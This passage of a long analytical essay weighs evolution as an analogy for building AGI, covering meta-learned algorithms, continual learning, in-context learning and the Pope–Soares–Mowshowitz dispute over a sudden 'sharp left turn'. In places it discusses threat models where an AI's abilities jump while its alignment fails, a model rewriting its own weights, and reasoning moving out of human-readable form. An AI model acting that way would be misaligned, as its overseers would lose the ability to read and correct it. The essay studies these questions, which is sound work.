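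Informed proposals need fewer trials, so Byrnes's argument about scarce trials becomes less important. But this doesn't turn the process into evolution, because the saving comes from knowledge about which designs are likely to work. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had hardly compared the different ways of finding such algorithms automatically. A search over code produces a program that people can at least try to read, while a search over a network's weights, as in DiscoRL, produces a table of numbers. This difference matters a great deal for the lead-designer condition.

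The system that proposes changes can also learn from the search. *Algorithm Discovery with LLMs* (Šurina, 2025) describes a method that uses reinforcement learning to retrain the language model on the algorithms it discovers. On three problems, including packing items into bins and finding short routes between cities, combining search with this retraining found better algorithms more efficiently. Gradient descent then changes how the model designs algorithms, in ways nobody specifies, although the algorithms it writes are still code.

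### The cases against the three conditions

The last column of the table shows whether each product works after the search that made it has stopped. This is the nearest available test, because none of these systems is an AGI.

| Case | Outer plus inner: does an automated search find another algorithm? | Outer as lead designer: does the search do most of the design? | Inner as AGI: does the product work without the search? |
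|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved loss functions (Co-Reyes and colleagues) | Yes | No. The search fills one gap in human code, and people can explain the result | Yes, as a rule for training agents on simple tasks and games |
| *AutoML-Zero* | Yes | Largely, but for very small programs that rediscover known methods | Yes, on small classification tasks |
| DiscoRL (Oh and colleagues) | Yes | In part. The search finds most of the update rule, and people understand only some of it | Yes, as a rule for training agents on games |
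| Sokoban network | Yes | For the planning method, yes. People designed the network and the training | Yes, on one kind of puzzle |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Yes | Disputed. Training put the reasoning into the weights, but human text may have supplied the method | Yes, on many kinds of question, with fixed weights |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes, with a language model proposing the changes | Shared between the search, the model and the people who set the problem | Yes, as code for a particular problem |
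| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes, with agents rewriting their own software | In part, for the software. The language model inside stays the same | Yes, as a coding agent |

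## Can a trained model keep learning on its own?

Every product of automated search in the table above still works after the search stops, but a general intelligence would also have to learn subjects its training left out. A person can learn a new subject without further evolution. Under the inner-as-AGI condition, a trained system would have to learn new subjects without the algorithm that trained it.

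### Byrnes's Case 1 and Case 5

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes expects AGI to work by online learning, which he calls Case 1. The outer algorithm would have to keep editing the system even while the system worked on a hard question, which goes beyond continuing to train an AGI after its release.

Suppose an AGI believes that demand usually falls as prices rise, and also that many studies find minimum wages don't cause unemployment. It notices the conflict, works out a subtler view that fits both, and then builds on that view. In Case 1, it does this the same way whether it is in training or answering a customer.

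Case 5 would meet all three of Byrnes's conditions, because the outer algorithm gives the system both knowledge and a way to extend that knowledge, and then stops. If someone gave the finished system a new textbook, it would know much more an hour later. Byrnes thought GPT-3 had the knowledge but only some of the ability to extend it, partly because its context window was finite. He accepts that Case 5 is possible, since a computer simulation of an adult's brain would be an example. The simulated brain would change its own synapses, using a rule that is part of the brain rather than part of the search that produced it. He knows of no example in nature, since he thinks even people start life with little or no knowledge.

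### Two obstacles

Byrnes's first argument against Case 5 is about what training rewards. Suppose developers train a network to read a biology textbook and answer a quiz. It can answer correctly by learning from the book or by using biology already stored in its weights. Case 5 needs both abilities, but the more biology the weights hold, the less the network gains from reading. Developers can reward stored knowledge alone by withholding the book, which is roughly how they trained GPT-3. Byrnes couldn't see how to reward learning alone, since stored knowledge makes any learning task easier. Evolution didn't have this problem because a genome is too small to hold what an adult knows, so the brain had to learn. A similar limit on a network would also keep out the knowledge that Case 5 requires.

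This obstacle looks smaller than Byrnes suggested. No network can know in advance what a new novel, a private codebase or a newly invented game contains, so training on such material rewards learning no matter how much the network already knows. Even ordinary pretraining does this to some extent, because the early chapters of a book help to predict the later ones. It is less clear whether this teaches the network to build concepts on top of other concepts, or mainly to look things up earlier in the text.

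Byrnes's second argument is that the core problem of AGI would need two solutions. Gradient descent would have to build an ever-better understanding of the world in the weights, and the network would have to do the same in its activations by a completely different method. He thinks developers would get the first solution working, struggle with the second, and then leave the first one running. If a later GPT became an AGI, he expected it to get there by Case 1.

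Gradient descent would find the second solution, so engineers wouldn't have to. But Byrnes is right that a team with one working solution has little reason to wait for another. So far, developers have mostly avoided both. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes how developers keep the weights of released models fixed and rely on long context windows, stored notes and searchable databases.

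### Can notes replace changes to the weights?

Shah thought the main disagreement was over whether an AGI could be reasonably efficient without editing its own weights after training. He thought it could, by using an external memory or a large internal state. He thought constantly editing the weights might well be the most efficient method, but he would have been surprised if it was better by many orders of magnitude. He expected developers to alternate between training a system and using it, with each period of use lasting days or longer.

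Byrnes agreed that this was the crux, but thought fixed weights would limit what an AI could do, however much computation it had. He gave the example of a new bicycle mechanic, who after a while knows thousands of connected things, such as how a loose chain looks, how it feels to the rider, and that touching it will leave grease on a finger. Byrnes compared these pieces of knowledge to small programs that sit idle until they are needed. A notebook can hold just as many facts, but they don't come to mind on their own, so the more the mechanic writes down, the more he overlooks. Byrnes thought the same was true of an AI's working memory.

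Shah found this reasonable but still didn't see why the knowledge had to be in the weights. Ngo found it strange that an AI might learn English in training and French in use, and store the two languages in entirely different ways. He also asked what would happen to a false belief in the weights if the AI later read a correction. Shah thought it was plausible that the two languages would be stored differently. Adults seem to learn languages differently from children, and on one theory of sleep, the brain moves the day's experiences into its synapses overnight. He expected something like gradient descent to move an AI's notes into its weights from time to time.

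Byrnes also suspected that activations could hold much less than weights. A model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B stores about 164,000 numbers for each token (a short piece of text) in its context, so a million tokens would take 164 billion numbers, more than twice as many as the model has weights. But the model calculates these numbers from the text, and with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, a million tokens carry at most 17 million bits of information. That is plenty for a textbook, but perhaps not for everything a person learns over a career. So for a single subject, storage is less of a problem than whether the model can use what it has stored.

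### Ngo's test

Ngo agreed that an AGI would need some way of editing its weights while in use, but asked how much this would differ from its earlier training. If developers kept running gradient descent with a smaller learning rate, he would move a little towards Byrnes's view, though he would probably still consider evolution a good analogy for the early part of training. If the system instead used an update rule it had acquired through meta-learning, which he thought more likely, the analogy would hold.

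Shah had suggested that developers might build many specialised systems with a lot of built-in knowledge, and no AGI that learns by reading. Ngo said this would count more heavily against his view, because training would then look more like the way people acquire skills during their lives, and less like evolution.

Ngo's test depends on who designed the update rule, so it is relevant to both the lead-designer and inner-as-AGI conditions. It doesn't cover the possibility Shah raises that a system might learn everything it needs without changing its weights. Such a system would satisfy the inner-as-AGI condition most directly.

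### How models learn from their context

After GPT-3, researchers tried to find out how in-context learning works. One early answer was that the network runs its own version of gradient descent. Suppose a model sees some pairs of numbers, xᵢ and yᵢ, and has to predict y for a new x. Gradient descent could fit the rule y = wx by starting at w = 0 and taking one step to reduce the squared error. Its prediction would then be

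ŷ = α Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a learning rate α of 0.2, the step gives w = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6, which is correct. A simplified attention layer can carry out the same calculation. It compares the new x with each earlier xᵢ and adds up the yᵢ, weighting each by how well its xᵢ matches x.

According to *Context Collapse* (2026), von Oswald and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers trained on tasks like this approximate gradient descent and can learn refinements that account for curvature. Ahn and colleagues proved that the best possible network of this simplified kind performs one step of gradient descent with a rescaled gradient. A network with more attention layers can take more steps.

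Each training task used new examples, so the network couldn't know the answers beforehand. This removes Byrnes's first obstacle on a very small scale, and it supports the analogy because nobody wrote the network's internal learning method. But fitting a line is much simpler than learning a subject. *Learning without training* (2025) points out that the studies on standard transformers mostly used prompts made of input-output pairs. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theoretical result that a model reading its examples in order can end up with a version of gradient descent that isn't guaranteed to reach the best answer. That survey still treats how in-context learning works as an open question.

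*Learning without training* offers a more general description. Suppose a layer multiplies its input a by weights W, and the context changes the input to a + Δa. The output is the same as if the input had stayed at a and the weights had changed:

W(a + Δa) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = (WΔa)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

For single numbers, if W = 3, a = 2 and Δa = 1, both sides equal 9 when ΔW = 1.5. The identity blurs the line between activations and weights, as Shah's argument requires. But it holds for any change to the input, including a useless one, so it doesn't show that the model has learned anything. The implied weight change also lasts only as long as the context.

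### Long tasks and unfamiliar games

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Its figure for GPT-4, from 2023, is about three and a half minutes. By May 2026, its figure for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. These models work with fixed weights, so they can evidently keep track of long tasks without online learning. This is weaker evidence that they can learn a new subject, because the people in the comparison already have the relevant skills and the models already have them from pretraining.

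ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing learning itself. Its small turn-based games have no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal, and plan. Scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September 2026 results for two harnesses (the software that connects a model to the games). The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories (compaction).

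| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions. Under the Standard harness, Astra invented its own shorthand to record where objects were, how they interacted and what it planned to do next.

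OpenAI had already measured how memory affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described two problems with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because the scores come from different harnesses.

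These results favour Shah's view. In both comparisons, better memory produced a large gain without any change to the weights. OpenAI trains its models to use retained reasoning, so part of the gain may come from restoring the conditions they were trained under. The games are also a limited test, because their rules are fixed, they require only basic knowledge, and Astra could describe what mattered in a few lines of notes. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI.

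### Would a frozen model understand linear algebra?

Byrnes renewed his argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). He imagines developers training a language model on text that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They then put textbooks on the subject into its context window and ask for results that go beyond the books. A person who knew no linear algebra could do this after weeks or months of study. Byrnes predicts the model would fail.

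His reason is that each concept depends on earlier ones. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, and a transformer has to work through these steps in a fixed number of layers before it produces the next token. If each new concept took ten layers, a model with 96 layers could build nine concepts on one another. The model can write down its conclusions, but Byrnes says these notes are just more textbook material to understand, with the same weights and the same number of layers, when it produces the following token.

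A critic, Alex, answered that writing does help, because the model can choose words that its own early layers will understand quickly. Once it has found a good explanation of matrices, it can store that explanation as activations and use those activations when it reaches eigenvectors. Reinforcement learning could reward it for writing such explanations and for trying another when one fails. Alex agreed that current models would fail the test and became slightly less confident during the exchange, but still thought larger models might pass. Alex also doubted that an AI would need to learn so deeply to automate AI research, since it would already know the relevant fields.

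Byrnes identifies a real limit on what can happen between one token and the next, but he hasn't shown that a model can't overcome it with good notes. A textbook can't adapt to the person reading it, but a model could learn to write notes for itself. His evidence is also indirect. He cites the billions of dollars companies spend on training data, the trouble models have with unusual private codebases, and mathematicians' impression that models don't come up with useful new concepts. All of this is consistent both with models learning poorly from context and with their being unable to do so in principle. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when he described it.

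*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, proposes a way to train the ability that Alex has in mind. The method would reward a model for writing memories that help it on later tasks. Some of those tasks would be dissimilar, so that the model also learns when to ignore its memories. A penalty on length would keep the memories from overflowing the context window. Its author hadn't tested the idea.

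### Models that change their weights in use

Those who think something is still missing point out that a released model can store facts about a user but doesn't change its weights in response to mistakes. Transformer compares such a model to the man in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. If developers update the weights, the model may lose older knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers the lack of continual learning a huge obstacle to AGI, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suspects the problem is easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

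Several experimental systems do change their weights while in use, and most rely on gradient descent. In test-time training, a system briefly trains on the examples in a problem before answering it. In 2024, Akyürek and colleagues used this method to reach 53% on puzzles from the first ARC-AGI test with a language model of eight billion weights. In 2025, Zweiger and colleagues introduced SEAL, a model that writes its own study material and trains on it. Its accuracy on questions about passages it could no longer see rose from about 33% to 47%, but it tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones.

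Synapse, from Georgia Tech, uses a second language model to turn new information into articles, questions and answers for training. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers tested it on invented events set between 2030 and 2035, so no model could already know about them. Google's Gemma 3 answered 79% of questions correctly after this training, compared with 54% for a rival method. Looking up the facts in a database still worked better for exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed. This suggests, as does Shah's comparison with sleep, that weights and external memory are good for different things.

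On Ngo's test, all three methods support Byrnes, because people chose the rule that changes the weights. SEAL is the least clear case, since training taught it what to study. Google's Titans leaves more of the learning process to training. It adds a small memory network that changes its own weights when input is unexpected, while the main model stays fixed. The network uses a gradient to measure how unexpected the input is, so people still supplied the basic rule, but it learns in training how strongly to update and how much to forget.

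Google's Nested Learning divides a network into parts that change quickly and parts that change slowly. HOPE, a "self-modifying" model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. Of these systems, it is the closest to the learned update rule that Ngo bet on. But it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and Google didn't test whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. Ali Behrouz, who led the work, doubted that it was enough for continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told the publication Transformer that it probably just made the model forget a little less.

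*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that used no gradients. The researchers gave a Qwen model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers to practice problems, and a way to run itself. It could write code to alter the weights and test the result. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In a second task, the researchers overwrote part of a copy of the model with noise, which left the copy with almost no correct answers on image tests. The model restored it to 83% of the original accuracy. The versions with two, four and nine billion weights made no useful edits.

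Training produced the reasoning behind these edits, so the result supports the analogy by Ngo's test. But the model seems to have corrected a fault more than it learned anything new. Many of its failures happened because it ran out of space, and in one case it had repeated a single sentence 549 times. The researchers told it to reduce such failures and gave it a formula for weakening a chosen direction in its activations. Each session also began with the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from an automated newsroom, found no independent replication. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cautions more generally that although people can change a network's behaviour by editing its weights, this doesn't show that a language model can work out what the weights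 mean.

Fan and colleagues still describe ordinary language models as trained once and then frozen, so Douglas's prediction had not visibly come true by late 2026. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that researchers now mostly treat continual learning as a problem of managing context. According to a Substack summary of their paper, no single method works best everywhere. Some kinds of change require new weights, while good prompting can be enough for others.

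Existing tests can't settle whether fixed weights are enough for AGI. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* argues that these tests don't show whether a system can combine new facts with old knowledge, give up outdated beliefs, or use a fact without being asked for it directly. The paper introduces ImprintBench, which is meant to test these abilities. A more decisive experiment would give two copies of a model months to learn a subject missing from their training. One copy could only take notes, while the other could also change its weights. If the copy with fixed weights learned the subject as well as the other, Byrnes would lose his main reason for thinking that the outer algorithm must keep running.

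## Does humanity's rapid rise foretell a sudden jump in AI?

AGI could arrive gradually or suddenly, regardless of who designs it or how it learns. People who expect a sudden jump often point to humans. We have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees (about 86 billion versus 28 billion), yet only humans have been to the Moon.

### Soares's argument

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that some team will eventually train an AI that performs well in situations very different from those it met in training. It would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less by itself. Soares doubts that it would need training in its most impressive skills, since humans reached the Moon without being selected for rocket engineering over many generations.

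Part of Soares's reasoning doesn't depend on evolution. He thinks many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and that these lessons share a simple structure, much as facts about counting apples share the laws of arithmetic. A system that has learned enough of them should therefore tend to learn the rest. He thinks nothing similar pulls the system's goals towards what its developers want, so he expects its alignment to fail just as its abilities suddenly improve.

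Soares uses evolution to answer the objection that before any small team has such a powerful AI, a larger organisation, perhaps a state, will have a slightly weaker one and use it to keep the others in check. He replies that progress was not so even in the only real example we have of intelligence developing. With their machines, humans fly faster and higher than any other animal and carry far heavier loads. He says he isn't talking about AI that redesigns itself, since humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

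But his measures, such as top human airspeed, did not rise sharply until long after the human brain evolved. People with roughly modern brains lived 100,000 years ago, but nobody flew until the eighteenth century. Soares knew that people would credit culture instead of the brain for the rise, and he chose not to argue the point there.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had earlier suggested that evolution only looks abrupt because it changed what it was selecting for. For most of its history, it wasn't favouring the abilities that later made humans so successful. If it had favoured them throughout, humanity's rise might have looked smooth. Developers always try to make AI useful, so Christiano expected no comparable change in AI. Others answered that culture could still cause a jump if brains that were already good at learning alone suddenly became able to learn from each other.

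### Pope's explanation

Pope's case against the sharp left turn rests on culture. He says that in most species, what each generation learns is lost when it dies, and only changes to the genome carry over. But humans teach their children some of what they know. The children start with better material to learn from, add to it, and teach their own children.

To show how much this could matter, Pope compares the number of steps each process takes. He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

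2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.2 billion updates

If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes a lasting part of culture, that leaves about 120,000 updates per generation, compared with one from natural selection. Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. He considers this estimate conservative because each brain update probably gathers more information than a generation of selection does.

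This explanation doesn't require a sudden improvement in the brain. Pope thinks our ancestors' brains improved smoothly, but that this made little difference while what each person learned was lost when they died. Once people could pass on their knowledge, they could use an enormous capacity for learning that they already had.

### Is a brain update worth a generation of selection?

The figure of 100,000 depends on treating a brain update and a generation of selection as comparable steps, but they are very different. An update might record where someone left a spear, whereas a generation of selection acts on differences among thousands of whole lives, though each life contributes little information.

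Counting in bits doesn't settle how much faster culture is than selection, because estimates of selection's speed vary widely. If each update that enters culture is worth one bit, a person contributes 120,000 bits, about as much as several pages of plain text. Culture would then be about 400,000 times as fast as selection by Kimura's estimate of 0.29 bits per generation, but only 12 times as fast by MacKay's figure of about 10,000 bits for a sexual species. Nobody knows how many bits a brain update is worth. Pope also compares one person's brain with selection on a whole population. A thousand people make a thousand times as many updates, but they mostly learn the same things.

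The historical record shows that Pope's count can't be a measure of progress. About 4,400 generations of 20 years passed between 100,000 years ago and the beginnings of farming, about 12,000 years ago. By Pope's count, culture achieved as much as about 500 million generations of selection before farming began. Either early people added much less to culture than one part in 10,000, or a cultural step is usually worth much less than a genetic one.

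Pope's explanation could be right even without the number. Human technology has changed enormously in the last 10,000 years while human brains have changed very little, so most of the recent rise must have come from accumulated knowledge. But the arithmetic can't establish how large the hidden reserve was, or that passing on knowledge was enough to release it.

### Why Pope sees no such reserve in AI

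Developers put most of the compute for a model into one long training run and keep the results, rather than running billions of learning steps, deleting the result, and making one small change before starting again. Pope concludes that AI already has the advantage that culture gave to humans.

He grants that developers usually train each new model from scratch, which discards the compute spent on earlier ones. But each leading model has tended to use far more compute than the one before. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI historically increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. At that rate, all the earlier generations together used about 1% as much compute as the latest, so reusing it perfectly would hardly help. GPT-5 was an exception because it used less compute than its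 predecessor. Reuse would have helped more in that case, but by far less than a billionfold.

For AI to repeat humanity's rapid rise, Pope says, a developer would have to deliberately create an inner learning process whose training signal did not include human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation power as the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He thinks this would be a terrible idea even for someone who cared only about performance. For example, one meta-learning method used 10 to 40 times as much compute on its inner loop as on its outer one, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's compute.

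He also doubts that OpenAI used as much compute in total to tune GPT-4's design and training as it used for the final training run, let alone many times more. This claim can be checked against spending.

### What companies spend on experiments

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, combining a reported $3 billion for training with an estimated $2 billion for research. It estimated the cost of the final training runs separately, from each run's likely size and the price of renting chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) added two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public.

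| Company | Compute spending on R&D | Share spent on final runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

If OpenAI divided its spending similarly while developing GPT-4, Pope's guess was probably wrong. But the figures don't test the guess directly, because they cover 2024 and 2025, after GPT-4 was finished, and the other spending includes synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released, as well as tuning. OpenAI's totals also come from investor documents that included projections. Denain and Wu warn that a dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer calculations than a dollar spent on a final run, because chips sit idle while researchers fix bugs and wait for the next test.

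The error hardly matters for the speed claim. If OpenAI could somehow have put all its research compute into final runs, it would have had about ten times as much for them. Each GPT generation is a hundredfold increase, so a tenfold increase is half a generation on a logarithmic scale. Pope's argument concerns a factor of about a billion, or nine tenfold increases. The experiments weren't wasted either, because their results told OpenAI how to do the final runs.

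Better algorithms, as well as more compute, could produce a jump. One commenter suggested applying Pope's conditions to the whole industry. Each training run would be an inner process, and the outer process would be the competition in which companies copy whatever does well. Pope replied that no developer was likely to get 100,000 to a billion times as much compute as any earlier rival. The commenter objected that a better algorithm could make one run qualitatively different from the last without any such increase. Pope agreed that this was a likelier route to a jump, but said it wasn't the mechanism behind humanity's rise.

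### Exploding cars

Pope goes further than concluding that AI will probably develop smoothly. He thinks that if we understand why humanity rose so suddenly, and that cause is absent from AI development, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI, even as an illustration.

He compares evolution to a car maker called EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode. Engineers at other car makers worry that theirs will too, until they discover that insane space clowns run EVO-Inc. and use landmines as hubcaps. The other companies may still have trouble with their fuel tanks, but they can't learn about that from EVO-Inc.'s explosions. Trying to might even lead them to make mistakes, such as fitting armour next to the wheels.

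In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Pope's standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases, because the exact mechanism nearly always differs. He also asks why the inner process needs a billion times as much power, when being better at the relevant tasks might be enough. He adds that if EVO-Inc.'s cars had dominated the market for years, that would be some evidence about whether to trust car makers.

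Pope answered that the list describes only what it would take to repeat humanity's rise by the same mechanism, so other causes of trouble don't count against it. He also argued that humanity's sudden rise is evidence for a general tendency towards sharp turns only if the rise would have been less likely without that tendency. He thinks culture made it almost certain either way.

Suppose we start out 20% confident that such a tendency exists, and suppose it would have guaranteed humanity's sudden rise. Our confidence should increase only to about 22% if we think the rise had a 90% chance even without the tendency, but to about 71% if we think it had a 10% chance. So the value of evolution as evidence depends on how sure we are of Pope's explanation.

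Mowshowitz asks us to imagine that civilisation had taken millions of years to develop through slow, steady gains. He argues that we would then surely expect AI to develop more gradually, so humanity's rapid rise must be some evidence for a sudden jump. Pope considers that imagined world nearly impossible, and says it would overturn most of what he believes about how optimisation produces ability. Mowshowitz later accepted that if humanity's rise was bound to happen as it did, people should argue about the underlying causes instead. He is right that the rise is at least some evidence unless Pope's explanation is certain, but that evidence becomes weaker the more convincing the explanation is.

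### How well does anyone understand the human case?

Another critic thinks Pope's account of evolutionary history is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals already had several ways to pass things on outside the genome. Parents teach and their young imitate them, mothers influence their offspring through hormones, and beavers leave dams behind. Monkeys have mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when a monkey does something and when it sees another monkey do the same. These make up about 10% of neurons in two regions of the cortex, which the critic takes as a sign that monkeys can copy a great deal from their parents. If animals could already pass things on in these ways, it would be strange for evolution to have left a huge advantage of this kind unused.

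A reader replied that these channels are much weaker than speech. A beaver's offspring inherit a pond but no instructions for building one, and an animal that copies an action needn't know why it works. The reader thought Pope's argument would hold if he said that other animals don't keep improving on what earlier generations learned. That revision is reasonable, but it explains humanity's rise by the ability to build on what parents pass on, rather than by how much they pass on.

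The critic instead proposes that the decisive event was the start of cultural evolution. Ideas that spread from person to person began to vary and compete, as genes do, and this second search found fire, language and trade. It could start only once ideas were reproducing fast enough to last. If each person who knows a technique teaches it to an average of 0.9 people in the next generation, only 12% as many people will know it after 20 generations. If the average is 1.1, nearly seven times as many will. A small, smooth improvement in teaching or memory can therefore decide whether culture grows or dies out.

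If AI has a threshold like this, its abilities could jump without a vast reserve of unused compute. The critic doesn't claim to know whether it does. He thinks we know too little about early humans to say whether they needed more capacity for learning from others or a particular discovery, and that this uncertainty carries over to AI. This is a good objection to Pope's claim that we can learn nothing from evolution, but it does little to support Soares, because a poorly understood history is a weak basis for predicting a jump.

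### Passing ideas on and judging them

Byrnes thinks Pope left out most of what makes culture powerful. His January 2025 review of the dispute, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, divides progress into three parts: producing and sharing ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them. Language models already share ideas about as readily as people do, which is why Pope puts them on the human side of the transition. Byrnes argues that they still largely lacked the other two.

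His example is a group of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although they received no new data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess and Go program, could improve in a similar way because the rules of the game determined who had won. AI systems can also do this in formal mathematics, where software checks each proof. Mathematicians made progress for centuries without such software, by developing a sense of which ideas are coherent. People also use that kind of judgement in law, business and military strategy, where no program can score the answer.

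Byrnes accepted that chatbots can judge whether an idea is plausible, but thought they lacked a way to build on those judgements. A person who notices a mistaken belief can drop it for good, and scientists leave discredited ideas out of the next textbook. A language model could correct itself within its context window, but the correction did not carry over to the next conversation.

He therefore expects a real transition when AI systems can do all three things in any field. He doesn't think it can be a single step from no science to some science, because people are still going through the same cycle and transforming the world. Someone who saw humanity 100,000 years ago and again today would be astonished by the difference, and he is confident that another 100,000 years would astonish them even more.

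Byrnes still agrees with Pope that natural selection is too unlike AGI training to teach us much about it. His reason to expect rapid change depends on what a learner can do, not on what made it, so it would hold even if brains had been designed. He is unsure how sharp the transition will be. He thinks it might happen in a single training run with a better algorithm, but he would bet on something more gradual, perhaps lasting a couple of years.

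### Learning that AI still throws away

Pope wrote his essay before reasoning models became common. A reader later asked in the comments whether long chains of thought had brought back the arrangement he said no sensible developer would choose. The chain of thought would be the fast inner process, and the training that rewards correct answers would be the slow outer one.

Another commenter answered that training can use what the model wrote as well as whether it succeeded, whereas an animal's experiences don't enter its offspring's genome. Unlike a newborn, the model also begins each problem with everything it has already learned, including a good deal about human values. But the same commenter expected developers to move towards models that reason in a form people can't read, which would make that reasoning harder to use in training.

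We can't decide between them by counting steps. If a training step used 1,000 chains of 100,000 tokens each, the model would produce 100 million tokens per weight update, which isn't far below Pope's 1.2 billion brain updates per generation. But a weight update uses a gradient for every weight, so it can carry over much more of what happened than a generation of selection can.

The comparison is closer once a model is in use, because what it works out in one conversation is lost unless someone saves it. The critic who raised animal culture cites this loss as an example of how inefficiently AI still learns. Millions of conversations a day might contain the kind of reserve that Pope says AI lacks.

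There is some evidence that models do better when they keep what they learn while working. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, with no new training, once OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning. Pope explains humanity's rise in a similar way, as a sudden gain that came when what people learned during their lives was no longer discarded. But GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came within single games, so it doesn't show whether millions of copies of a model could combine what they learn. Much of what they learn might be repetitive, private or wrong. Developers can already train later models on records of earlier models' work, so at least some of this learning should come into use gradually.

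### Fast progress by another route

Pope still thinks AI could take off quickly. AI systems might contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They might also seek out new training data, for instance by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. He expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of culture, because neither would suddenly release a process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He also thinks researchers could study both in existing systems first.

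Byrnes objects that the amount of new data is a poor guide to how far an AI could get. Good scientists learn far more from each experiment than bad ones, and they often make discoveries in data that others have already published. An AI with excellent judgement might therefore progress quickly even if its laboratory produced new data slowly.

Mowshowitz thinks Pope's two routes closely resemble culture, in which people improve how they train other people and prepare material for their children to learn from. If an AI could do a human researcher's work, at a computer's speed and in many copies, he sees no reason research wouldn't accelerate by orders of magnitude. Even if AI took over the work one role at a time, the change might take only years, compared with decades for the information age, centuries for industry and millennia for farming. He considers that a sharp enough turn. Pope replied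 that a fast takeoff isn't enough for a sharp left turn, which also requires existing alignment to break down.

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as fast. Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years, so even his slow takeoff would involve much faster global growth than anyone has lived through.

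Whether AI research would speed itself up depends on how fast the research gets harder. Suppose AI systems do all of it, and each doubling of their ability doubles the amount of research they do per month. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, and the first takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third less than 7. If this continued without limit, all the doublings would fit into four years, though in reality something else would run short, such as chips for experiments. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. In this simple model, progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

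We can't get that number from human history, because humanity's rise did not include this loop. As Pope points out, evolution made very few changes to the brain's architecture while culture was taking off, and people have never been able to redesign their own brains. The record of AI is more relevant. The length of task that models can complete, as measured by METR, doubled at least eight times in the about three years between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview. That is very rapid progress, but comparing two models can't show how evenly it was spread over the ones in between, or how much of it came from AI's contributions to research.

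## Are AI systems themselves under natural selection?

Some researchers describe AI development as literal evolution, instead of using evolution as an analogy for training. Developers release many different systems, customers keep some and abandon others, and the next systems resemble those that did well. If this is natural selection, it might give AI systems traits that no developer chose.

### Hendrycks's argument

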